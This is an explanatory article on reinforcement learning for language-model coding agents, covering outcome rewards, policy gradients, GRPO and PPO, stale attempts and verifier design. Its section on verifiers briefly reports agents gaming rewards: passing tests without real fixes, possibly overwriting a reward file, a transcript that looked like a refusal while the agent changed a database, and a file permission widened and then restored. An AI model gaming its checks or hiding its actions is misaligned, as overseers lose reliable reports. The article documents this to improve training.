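# Learning from task outcomes: reward design and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

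## What does it mean for an agent to learn from task outcomes?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. AI developers now apply it to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of that work concerns agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and reading the results. An agent learns from task outcomes when its reward depends on whether it completed the task, regardless of how it did so.

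### The training loop

Moto is an open-source Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their software without using the real ones. A user once reported that Moto raised no error when asked to remove a permission that did not exist, whereas Amazon's own service does. That report and the project's code at the time now form a training task in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 such tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the collection and trained a model on parts of it in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*

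In one attempt at the moto bug, the agent might read the report, search the code for the function that removes permissions, write a short script that reproduces the fault, edit the function, rerun the script and stop. Each step is an action. The environment consists of the repository, the command line and whatever they return. Researchers call the whole run, from instruction to final score, an episode, a rollout or a trajectory; "attempt" here means the same thing.

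After the agent finishes, a program runs tests on the edited code that were hidden from the agent. The tests come from the programmers who originally fixed the bug. Some failed on the old code and must now pass (fail-to-pass tests). Others passed before and must still pass (pass-to-pass tests), which catches a fix that breaks something else. The attempt receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests serve here as the verifier, the general name for whatever turns a finished attempt into a reward. The 1 or 0 is an outcome reward, a single number given at the end for everything the agent did.

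Training changes the agent's policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding agent inside the Cursor editor, writes the policy as π_θ(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_{i−1}, y_{i−1}), where x is the task, the a's are actions, the y's are the tools' responses, and θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training can adjust. Because the policy gives probabilities, the same agent can handle the same bug report differently each time. One attempt may repair the right function while another patches a symptom somewhere else. Training uses this variation by adjusting θ to make actions from the better-rewarded attempts more probable.

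In each round of training, a set of tasks is drawn, the current policy attempts each task several times, a verifier checks the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. The next round starts from the updated policy. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with 16 tasks per round and 8 attempts per task, for a total of 10,240 attempts of up to 80 tool calls each. Their model had 9 billion weights, and a run took between 168 and 401 GPU hours. On 397 bug reports from projects outside the training set, the share the model resolved rose from 57.2% to 62.6%, averaged over three training runs on their best-checked tasks.

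Every attempt also needs its own clean copy of the environment, since one agent's edits would otherwise affect another's work. In *Agentic RL*, Wolfe quotes a team that launched 512 copies at once for each update, which crashed the software managing them.

"Learning" here means updating the model's weights. An agent may read an error message and correct itself during an attempt, but that correction exists only in its context and is lost when the attempt ends. Only a weight update lasts and can help with later tasks, such as fixing a bug in a different project.

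### Three sources of learning signal

A model has usually learned a great deal before it receives its first reward. In pre-training it learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the right answer is the token that actually came next. This teaches it Python, the conventions of bug reports and probably a fair amount about Amazon's error codes. But pre-training rewards matching the text whether the text is good or bad, so a botched fix on a web page counts as much as a sound one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web text is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

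Imitation, which papers call supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on demonstrations instead of web text. An engineer or a stronger model fixes the moto bug and records each search, edit and command, and the model trains to reproduce the record. The signal is dense because every token again has a right answer. But somebody has to supply the demonstration, and it shows only the situations that the demonstrator encountered, so the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

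An agent can learn from rewards for its own attempts without demonstrations, as long as there is a way to recognise success and the model sometimes succeeds. Because the model generates its own training data, the data become outdated as the model changes. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) points out that developers therefore normally discard attempts after using them for an update, even though generating them takes a lot of compute.

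*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared the three signals on one small model, pre-trained from scratch, by starting separate training runs from many points in its pre-training. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, outcome reward alone raised the model's first-try success on school-level maths problems from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at that stage didn't improve at all. After 10 billion tokens, reward worked better than imitation of one worked solution per problem. But when imitation used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, it gave a higher chance of at least one success in 8 or 32 tries. Reward also did less well against imitation on competition-level problems. These were maths questions with a single reply and no tools, which is very different from repairing a repository. Still, it makes sense that for agents too,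 reward is most useful where demonstrations are scarce and the model already has some success unaided.

In practice, developers combine several training signals in sequence. For Composer 2, Cursor took an existing model, continued its pre-training on data that was mostly code, trained it briefly by imitation, and then applied reinforcement learning.

### From human preferences to hidden tests

The present method grew out of work on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise far more easily than they can demonstrate or define. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the robot trained on those predictions.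 The backflip took about an hour of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2022. They trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to people's rankings of its answers, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The reward in this method is a prediction of human approval. That may be the best reward available for a request like "explain this politely", but for "fix this bug" one can test the result by running the code.

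*CodeRL* (2022) based the reward for a program-writing model on the results of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of code. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the general approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which keeps the existing training procedure but replaces the reward model with a checking function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used this approach to train R1-Zero without an imitation stage. The reward came from fixed rules that checked final answers in mathematics, results from running code against test cases, and a check that the output followed a set format. Over 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, the model's first-try accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The DeepSeek team left learned reward models out of this training because they had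 seen models exploit them.

R1-Zero wrote one long answer and stopped, so its environment played no part until the end. The moto task takes its format from a different line of work. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and similar requests from 12 Python projects to test language models, and the best model of the time resolved 1.96% of them. Collections such as SWE-Gym adapted the format for training, and by 2025 several groups were training agents on it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of this work, concludes that running the tests is the most faithful reward wherever tests exist. *T1* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a 122-billion-weight model working at a command line. Its target benchmarks include tasks in which an agent must search hundreds of past versions of a program for the one that introduced a fault, repair it, rebuild the program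 and prove that the repair holds. An early mistake in such a task stays in the environment, and the agent has to deal with it in every later step.

### Attempts, tokens and tasks

Claims that a training method is "efficient" can refer to at least three quantities, which can change independently. These are the number of attempts in the environment, the amount of computation (for which the number of tokens the model generates is a rough measure), and the number of distinct tasks that somebody has to collect. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of attempts in one round of training as B × G, for B tasks with G attempts each, and the number of tokens as the total length of those attempts.

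Suppose four teams want the same improvement in the same bug-fixing agent. All the figures here are invented.

| Approach | Distinct tasks | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 500 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500 million |
| Long written review after every attempt | 500 | 4,000 | 200,000 | 800 million |
| Abandoning unpromising attempts early | 500 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 300 million |
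| Few tasks, many repeats | 50 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 million |

The team that reviews every attempt needs 60% fewer attempts but uses 60% more tokens. Giving up early uses 40% fewer tokens but takes 50% more attempts. The team with 50 tasks has far fewer tasks to collect but uses twice as much of everything else. Which team did best depends on what is scarce. Written reviews are well worth the extra tokens if each attempt ties up a laboratory instrument for a day, but not if attempts run in inexpensive software copies and processors are the bottleneck. "Sample efficiency" properly refers to how much the model improves per attempt.

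Published results show the same distinctions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem could match training on thousands. This greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, but the model still had to answer the one problem many times. Composer 2, at the other extreme, never trains on the same prompt twice. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, predict a coding agent's final reward from the early part of an attempt. Their training used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on full attempts and ended 1.9 points higher. This reduces computation but not necessarily the number of attempts.

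The confusion persists partly because few people measure both kinds of efficiency. A survey by Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods, some of which make each attempt more efficient to run while others reduce the work that learning requires. Only 12 reported a gain in both. Generating attempts takes much of the time in each round of training, 49% to 58% in the survey's own measurements and from about 70% to over 90% in those of other groups.

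### Two problems

The reward may not measure what its designers intended. In the moto task, the hidden tests check both the kind of error and the exact wording of its message, which the bug report never gives. Zhang and colleagues' model passed in none of eight attempts, but it passed in seven of eight after they added one sentence to the task stating the message. The original zeros were therefore weak evidence about its ability to fix the bug. Tests also sometimes accept wrong code, and an agent that trains for long enough may find ways to pass without doing the work. The builders of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, therefore audit each training task for such openings, checking for instance whether the agent could reach the expected answer or overwrite the file that holds its reward.

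An agent may learn little even from an accurate reward. If an attempt with eighty tool calls earns a single 1 or 0, the agent can't tell from that score whether the third search or the sixtieth edit decided the result. Working out which actions mattered is the problem of credit assignment. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding agent, lists it alongside sparse rewards among the main obstacles to training on long tasks. *Tev* (2026), which builds long tasks for training, similarly argues that when agents are rewarded only for completing a task, they learn almost nothing from tasks they rarely complete. The training method that Zhang and colleagues used compares eight attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which all eight pass or all eight fail. This happened in 1,475 of the 3,840 groups in their runs on the original, uncorrected tasks.

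## How does a pass or a fail change the model?

The hidden tests for the moto bug return a 1 or a 0, and training has to turn that number into a small change to each of several billion weights. In imitation learning, training computes these changes by differentiating the model's error, which is a smooth function of the weights. The test result can't be differentiated this way, because the tests run on the finished code, and a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the code, and therefore the result, unchanged. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions, which do depend smoothly on the weights.

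### From a reward to a gradient

Write τ for one complete attempt, R(τ) for its reward, and p_θ(τ) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces that attempt. Training tries to maximise the expected reward

J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over every possible attempt. When rewards are 1 or 0, J is simply the pass rate. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest, and each update moves the weights a short way in that direction. The derivation below follows Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook.

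The reward of a given attempt doesn't depend on the weights. Only its probability does, so

∇J = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇p_θ(τ).

Nobody can add up all possible attempts. But running the agent samples attempts in proportion to p_θ(τ), so an average over a sample would do, provided that each term in the sum contained the factor p_θ(τ). The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies it. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, one can replace ∇p with p ∇log p:

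∇J = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ].

Here E means the average over attempts that the current model makes. What remains is to break the attempt into its parts. If h_i stands for everything that precedes action i (the task x, the earlier actions and the tools' responses), then

p_θ(τ) = P(x) × Π_i [ π_θ(a_i | h_i) × P(y_i | h_i, a_i) ].

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The probability of drawing the task and the probabilities of the tools' responses don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero and they drop out:

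∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ_i ∇log π_θ(a_i | h_i) ].

This is the policy gradient in its simplest form. The trainer needs only the probabilities the language model gave to its own tokens, not a model of how the command line or the repository behaves.

The formula is easier to check in a case with a single decision. Suppose the agent either reproduces the moto fault before editing, with probability p, or edits straight away, and that one weight θ sets p through the curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Suppose also that reproducing the fault always leads to a pass and editing straight away always leads to a fail. The pass rate is then p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5. The policy gradient gives the same value by averaging over attempts. An attempt that reproduces the fault contributes a reward of 1 times the slope of log p, which is 1 − p = 0.5. An attempt that edits straight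 away contributes 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.25.

In practice, training software leaves out the environment terms by masking the tokens the model didn't write. The record of an attempt is a single text in which the agent's commands alternate with file listings, error messages and test output. The software labels each token 1 if the model wrote it and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the token's contribution to the update by that label. The model still uses the tool output as context for its next action, but the update doesn't directly change the probability the model assigns to that output. Without the mask, a pass would train the model to write file listings and stack traces itself, and a fail would train it to assign lower probability to real error messages. Wolfe describes the same masking in ToRL, a method for training models to use a code interpreter.

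### Baselines

The formula gives the right direction on average, but the estimate from a single attempt can point in almost any direction. If we add 100 to both rewards in the example, a pass earns 101 and a fail earns 100. The best policy and the slope of 0.25 stay the same, but one attempt now contributes either 101 × 0.5 = +50.5 or 100 × (−0.5) = −50. We would need about 40,000 attempts to bring the typical error of the average down to the size of the slope. If we first subtract 100.5 from each reward, both outcomes contribute exactly +0.25.

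The number subtracted is called a baseline, b. It leaves the average gradient alone because its own contribution is zero:

Σ_a π_θ(a | h) b ∇log π_θ(a | h) = b Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | h) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so no update can raise them all together, and adding the same bonus to every action's reward doesn't change the average update. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action being evaluated, though it may depend on the task and on what has happened so far. It also requires that the actions come from the same policy whose gradient the trainer computes, a condition that large training systems routinely break.

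The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, meaning how much better the attempt went than expected. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the agent learns only from its passes. With a baseline near the task's usual pass rate, failing an easy task or passing a hard one gives a strong signal. Policy-gradient methods differ mainly in how they obtain this baseline.

### Eight attempts at one task

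GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, gets its baseline by letting the agent attempt the same task several times. For a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose two of eight attempts at the moto task pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each fail gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

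| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to lopsided groups. Measured by the summed sizes of its eight advantages, a group with a single pass has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. But Lambert points out that a model should perhaps learn a lot from a lone pass at a very hard task.

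For an agent, it matters more that the whole attempt shares one advantage. In the multi-step version of GRPO that *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes before proposing a refinement, the same advantage applies to every token the model wrote, from its first search to its last edit. The update therefore makes useful steps in a failed attempt less likely too. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says that many failed attempts are near misses, in which the agent finds the right region of the code but overlooks something decisive, such as the exact format that a test requires. GRPO penalizes the successful search as much as the oversight.

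Some of this evens out across the group. If all eight attempts open with the same search, its tokens receive two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which cancel. If both passing attempts and three of the failing ones find the right function, that step gets a net push of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73. So over many attempts, the model learns to favor steps that make success more likely. But it becomes less likely to repeat a good step that happens to occur only in failed attempts, and eight attempts of eighty steps each will contain many such steps. Several methods, covered in a later section, try to assign credit more finely.

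The length of an attempt also affects the update. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so that long and short attempts count equally. It therefore penalizes each token in a failed attempt of 60,000 tokens only a third as much as each token in a failed attempt of 20,000. According to Lambert, such biases can lead a model to overthink or to avoid strategies that need more tokens. The alternatives are to weight all tokens in the batch equally or to divide every attempt's contribution by the same fixed length.

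### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the group leaves the weights unchanged. When each attempt passes independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

At a pass rate of 50%, 0.8% of groups have no effect on the model. This share rises to 66% at a pass rate of 5% and 92% at 1%. The formula is symmetrical, so the share is also 66% at a pass rate of 95% and 92% at 99%.

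A uniform pass rate of about 11% (or 89%) would produce the 38% share of such groups in Zhang and colleagues' runs, though real collections mix easy tasks with hopeless ones. Making groups larger reduces this share only slowly. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 64 attempts still has a 53% chance of containing no pass. Developers therefore often choose training tasks by pass rate.

### PPO's clipped update

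Since attempts are expensive, trainers like to take several gradient steps on the same batch, commonly up to four. After the first step the model is no longer quite the one that made the attempts, and repeated steps on the same few attempts can change it too much. PPO limits this by tracking, for each token, the ratio

ρ = π_θ(a | h) / π_old(a | h),

the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The quantity to maximise, averaged over tokens, is

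min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is often 0.2. Take a token that originally had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the update raises its probability as usual until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that point the expression is flat in ρ, and the token stops contributing. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. A token that has moved the wrong way, say a good one that has dropped to 0.07, still gets the full correction.

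At the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing, and with only one step per batch the method reduces to the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping can also hold back tokens that should gain a lot. If a token's probability starts at 0.001, the update stops raising it at 0.0012, which is a problem if the token begins a step that the agent rarely tries and badly needs. Lambert describes a variant, CISPO, that limits each token's weight but still lets every token contribute to the update.

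GRPO normally uses the same clipping. It differs from PPO mainly in its baseline.

### A learned baseline

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. The critic is usually a copy of the language model with a different output, and its prediction V is called the value. Training reduces the squared difference between V and the reward that followed. Because the critic makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give different parts of one attempt different advantages.

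It does so by looking at how the prediction changes. For an action at step t with immediate reward r_t (zero until the end, under outcome reward), the change is

δ_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t).

The advantage combines this change with the later ones, and a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the later ones lose weight:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The general formula also discounts later rewards, but researchers normally omit this discounting for language models. The following example uses invented predictions for a failed attempt at the moto task.

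| Action | Predicted chance of passing | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty function | 0.25 → 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.025 | −0.25 |
| Makes a wrong edit | 0.50 → 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Stops, and the tests fail | 0.10 → 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ = 0, the search gets credit even though the attempt failed, which can't happen with GRPO. But that credit depends entirely on the critic's predictions, so a bad critic would reward bad steps. With λ = 1, the changes add up to the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that step. The critic is then only a baseline, and the update again makes the useful search less likely.

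Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × length), which approaches 1 as attempts grow longer. A gap between the result and the critic's prediction at the end of an attempt then still counts at about half strength for the first token, so the critic's predictions temper the effect of the final result on early steps but don't replace it. Their calculation also skips the environment's text, because the model did not write it, and compares the prediction at the end of one action with the prediction at the start of the next.

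A critic the same size as the model roughly doubles the memory that training needs and adds computation, but it lets PPO learn from one attempt per task. PPO can even learn when every attempt at a task fails, because a fail where the critic predicted a 30% chance of success has an advantage of −0.3. This works only until the critic learns that attempts at the task always fail, when its prediction and the advantage both fall to zero. GRPO needs no critic, but it needs several attempts per task and cannot use any of them until the slowest has finished.

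### Attempts from an older or slightly different model

That wait adds to the time spent generating attempts, which already takes up much of training. If every processor must finish before an update can start, most sit idle while a few long attempts run. Many developers therefore train asynchronously, with some processors generating attempts continuously while others update the weights and periodically send over new versions. An attempt may begin under one version of the model and end several versions later.

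Such stale attempts violate the assumptions behind the gradient. The formula averages over what the current model would do, but old attempts over-represent what an earlier model did. The baseline's contribution also no longer cancels, because it was zero only when the trainer differentiated the same probabilities that generated the actions. Any non-zero average advantage then moves the weights in a direction unrelated to which actions worked. Lambert describes how this drift can pull the model back towards its outdated version, and how the resulting errors may compound. A recent remedy, score centering, calculates the drift at each token and subtracts it.

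Even for a brand-new attempt, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model give the same token slightly different probabilities from the same weights, because they round numbers differently and carry out operations in a different order. These differences build up over thousands of tokens. The tokens themselves can also differ if the system stores an attempt as plain text and later splits it into tokens again. The trainer then evaluates tokens that the agent never chose. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had to deal with this problem when it built the asynchronous training system for its model GLM-5 (*GLM-5*, 2026).

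The standard correction is importance weighting, which estimates an average under one distribution, p, from samples of another, q, by weighting each sample by p/q. If a token had a probability of 0.2 when the agent wrote it and has 0.3 now, the current model would write it 1.5 times as often, so it gets a weight of 1.5. This removes the bias but can greatly increase the variance. A token whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.2 gets a weight of 20, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

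Weighting whole attempts is worse, because the weight of an attempt is the product of its tokens' weights. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the attempt's weight is about 21,000. Most methods therefore weight each token separately. This is an approximation, because it ignores that the current model might never have reached the same point in the task. Many methods also cap the weights, often at 2, which limits the variance but adds a small bias.

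Hou and colleagues use a stricter rule. They divide a token's current probability by its probability when the agent wrote it, and they discard the token from the update if this ratio falls outside a set range, which was 0.2 to 4 for their coding agent. PPO's clipping doesn't give the same protection, because it blocks only updates that would move a token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. If a token from a failed attempt has become ten times as likely since the agent wrote it, standard PPO pushes its probability down with ten times the usual force.

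In the experiments, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and a PPO variant without the new rule collapsed after about 90. With the rule, training remained stable for around 1,000 updates.

### Why some coding agents returned to PPO

GRPO is still the most common choice for training agents. Classical theory favours methods with a critic because they reduce variance, yet GRPO spread widely because it is simpler and performs competitively (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). But in 2026, some developers of coding agents for long tasks went back to PPO. Z.ai used it for GLM-5.2, and the KAT-Coder-V2.5 team used it with a critic that receives information the agent doesn't have.

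Z.ai's explanation, which Wolfe quotes, concerns attempts that produce more text than a model can handle at once. The agent then replaces its history with a summary and continues, a step called compaction, and training treats each stretch between summaries as a separate record. One attempt may produce two records and another seven, all of different lengths, so it's no longer obvious what to compare when using a group average. A critic avoids this problem because it assesses each record separately. Z.ai kept the approach for its next model, GLM-5.3, and applied it to more environments, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

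Compaction alone doesn't rule out group comparisons. Yin and colleagues train search agents with a form of GRPO that calculates one advantage per complete attempt and applies it to all of that attempt's records. The better argument for PPO is probably that it avoids waiting. In a group, attempts that finish early wait for the slowest one and become more stale as the model is updated. PPO uses a critic instead of a group, so each attempt can enter training as soon as it ends.

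Hou and colleagues ran the most direct test. Z.ai used their method for GLM-5.2, and two of them worked on it as interns at the company. They trained a 30-billion-weight model on batches of 128 attempts, either 16 tasks with eight attempts each under GRPO or 128 tasks with one attempt each under their version of PPO. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the untrained model solved 23.0%. GRPO with the new rule for stale tokens raised this to 27.0%, and PPO with the same rule raised it to 29.8%. The gap between the methods is only 14 tasks, so it is weak evidence that PPO is better.

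Their results in competition mathematics, where the model could run Python code, help separate the causes of the improvement. On the 2025 AIME, standard GRPO reached 84.2% before it collapsed, GRPO with the stale-token rule reached 93.5%, and the full PPO method reached 97.3%. About 70% of the full method's improvement over standard GRPO came from handling stale tokens better, which doesn't require a critic.

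Hou and colleagues also had to train the critic carefully. They trained it on a large amount of data beforehand, updated it twice for every update of the agent, and froze the part of the network that made its training unstable. Unfreezing that part lowered the AIME score to 90.6%. Replacing the critic with a running average of each task's last eight rewards lowered the score to 79.8%, slightly below the model's score of 80.4% before reinforcement learning.

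Without such measures, PPO may well do worse than GRPO. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on simulated household tasks, and it succeeded on 54.4% of them after ordinary PPO and 72.8% after GRPO. On a simulated shopping site, it succeeded on 51.5% of tasks after PPO and 56.8% after GRPO. To test the critic, they stopped attempts partway, sampled several possible next actions, and continued from each one several times to see which led to better results. The critic ranked the actions fairly well near the end of a task, but little better than chance far from the end. On these tasks, it was therefore least reliable about early decisions, where a single final reward is also least informative.

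## How is success turned into a number?

The policy gradient works the same way whatever the reward represents, so what the model learns depends heavily on how developers compute the score. They need a verifier that checks the finished attempt and a formula that converts the results into one number, often with deductions for errors or delay.

### What the main verifiers detect and miss

Hidden software tests run the agent's code and check whether it behaves as the test writers expected. They measure only the code's behaviour on the tested inputs. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team note that a patch that only suppresses a bug's symptom earns the same reward as one that fixes the cause, if both pass the tests.

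The tests also have to suit the kind of task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how MiniMax chooses tests for three kinds. For bug fixes, the company uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as in the moto task. For new features, it relies on the tests that the original programmers added with the feature, since these often can't run at all on the old code. For speeding up a program, it looks for tests that show a stable difference in performance between the old and improved code.

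When an agent buys, books or edits something, the result is stored in a database, where a program can check it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generated 500 artificial websites, including shops and banks, and gave each task a condition that the site's records must meet. A purchase counts if the order exists, whatever the agent writes about it. Such checks are exact, but they cover only the conditions their writer listed, and usually only the final state. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures how often coding agents do harm while completing a task, checks the final state, so it misses a file permission that an agent widens and later restores.

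Comparing the agent's answer with a known one takes the fewest resources of any method. It suits mathematics, factual searches and some office work. When MiniMax selects training examples for spreadsheet tasks, it recalculates the formulas in the agent's workbook and compares the cell values with a reference. A match doesn't show how the agent reached the answer, and a model may remember the answer to a search question instead of looking it up. MiniMax therefore keeps a search attempt only if the answer is based on evidence that the agent retrieved.

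For some tasks nobody knows the best answer, but a program can measure how good an answer is. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained an agent to write programs for 22 past machine-learning competitions and scored the predictions on held-out data. A measured score can distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one, which a pass or fail result can't. But scores from different tasks may not be comparable. In 15 of the competitions the measure had a fixed range and higher was better, so Tian and Yang used it directly. In the other seven, lower was better and the measure had no upper limit, so they used the position the result would have taken on the competition's leaderboard.

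When no program can check the work, developers ask a language model to grade it against written criteria, called a rubric. Wang and colleagues did this for 671 web-design tasks, with about 26 criteria per task. Their judges ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. The treatment of ties may explain part of this low agreement. Agreement on head-to-head comparisons matters more for training than agreement on rankings, because GRPO compares individual attempts at the same task.

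A judge can also assess only what it receives. Code and a screenshot don't show whether a menu opens when someone clicks on it. Wang and colleagues had a model plan a series of clicks and keystrokes, ran them in a real browser, and gave the judge frames from a recording. Training against this judge produced better pages than training against judges that received only code and still images. Relying on the agent's own account is even riskier. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), some attempts looked like refusals in the transcript even though the agent had changed the database.

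Judges that can run code make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues asked several models to assess complete programs that other models had written for 104 specifications, and checked the judgments against the original projects' tests. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best of up to four programs 70.4% of the time. Some judges read the code without running it, and others repaired the program before grading it. Repeatedly revising the instructions raised a weaker judge's accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules then lowered it to 59.6%.

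### Full marks or partial credit

Suppose a program faces n tests in a fixed order and passes k of them before its first failure. *RefineRL* (2026), on competitive programming, compares three rewards:

- pass or fail: 1 if k = n, otherwise 0
- linear: k/n
- squared: (k/n)²

With ten tests, the linear reward rises by 0.1 for each test passed. The squared reward rises by 0.01 for the first test passed and by 0.19 for the last, so finishing the task adds much more reward than starting it.

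Partial credit helps because it distinguishes between failures. If all eight attempts in a group fail, a fraction-of-tests reward still gives a higher score to one that passed seven tests than to one that passed two. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared this reward with an all-or-nothing reward. The fraction-of-tests reward was clearly ahead early in training, but by the end it had only a slight advantage in first-try success and did worse on the chance of at least one success in many tries. The sets of training problems solved under the two rewards had only 97 differences. At least for single programs, partial credit seems to speed up learning without making harder problems solvable.

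One reason may be that tests differ in difficulty. If eight of ten tests check easy cases, a program can earn 0.8 without addressing the real problem. *Beyond Binary* (2026) therefore replaces the plain count with a weighted sum, so the designer can give hard tests more influence.

Credit for early stages can distort the reward even more. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The paper uses these stages because many of the model's programs crashed or printed nothing. But a program that prints one irrelevant word gets 0.6, while passing the tests adds at most 0.4.

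Zhang, Cheng and colleagues combine partial credit with penalties. The reward for each step on one of their websites is

r = success + α × (change in progress) − γ × (rejected update) − η.

Here success is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Progress is the weighted share of intermediate conditions that currently hold, such as having created the right record. An update is rejected if it breaks the site's rules, and η is a small penalty for every step. Because the formula rewards changes in progress, undoing and redoing the same step gains nothing. The policy succeeded on 58.7% of tasks with this detailed reward and 42.6% without it. The policy had fewer than 10 million weights, far fewer than a language model, so the size of the gain may not be the same for language models.

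### A bug fix with ten tests

Developers also penalize time or length, since a slow agent costs more and keeps its user waiting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several methods for limiting the length of answers. ThinkPrune gives no reward to an answer that exceeds a token limit, and lowers that limit as training proceeds. DAPO deducts more the further an answer runs over its limit. LEASH adjusts the size of the penalty depending on whether recent answers were too long or too short.

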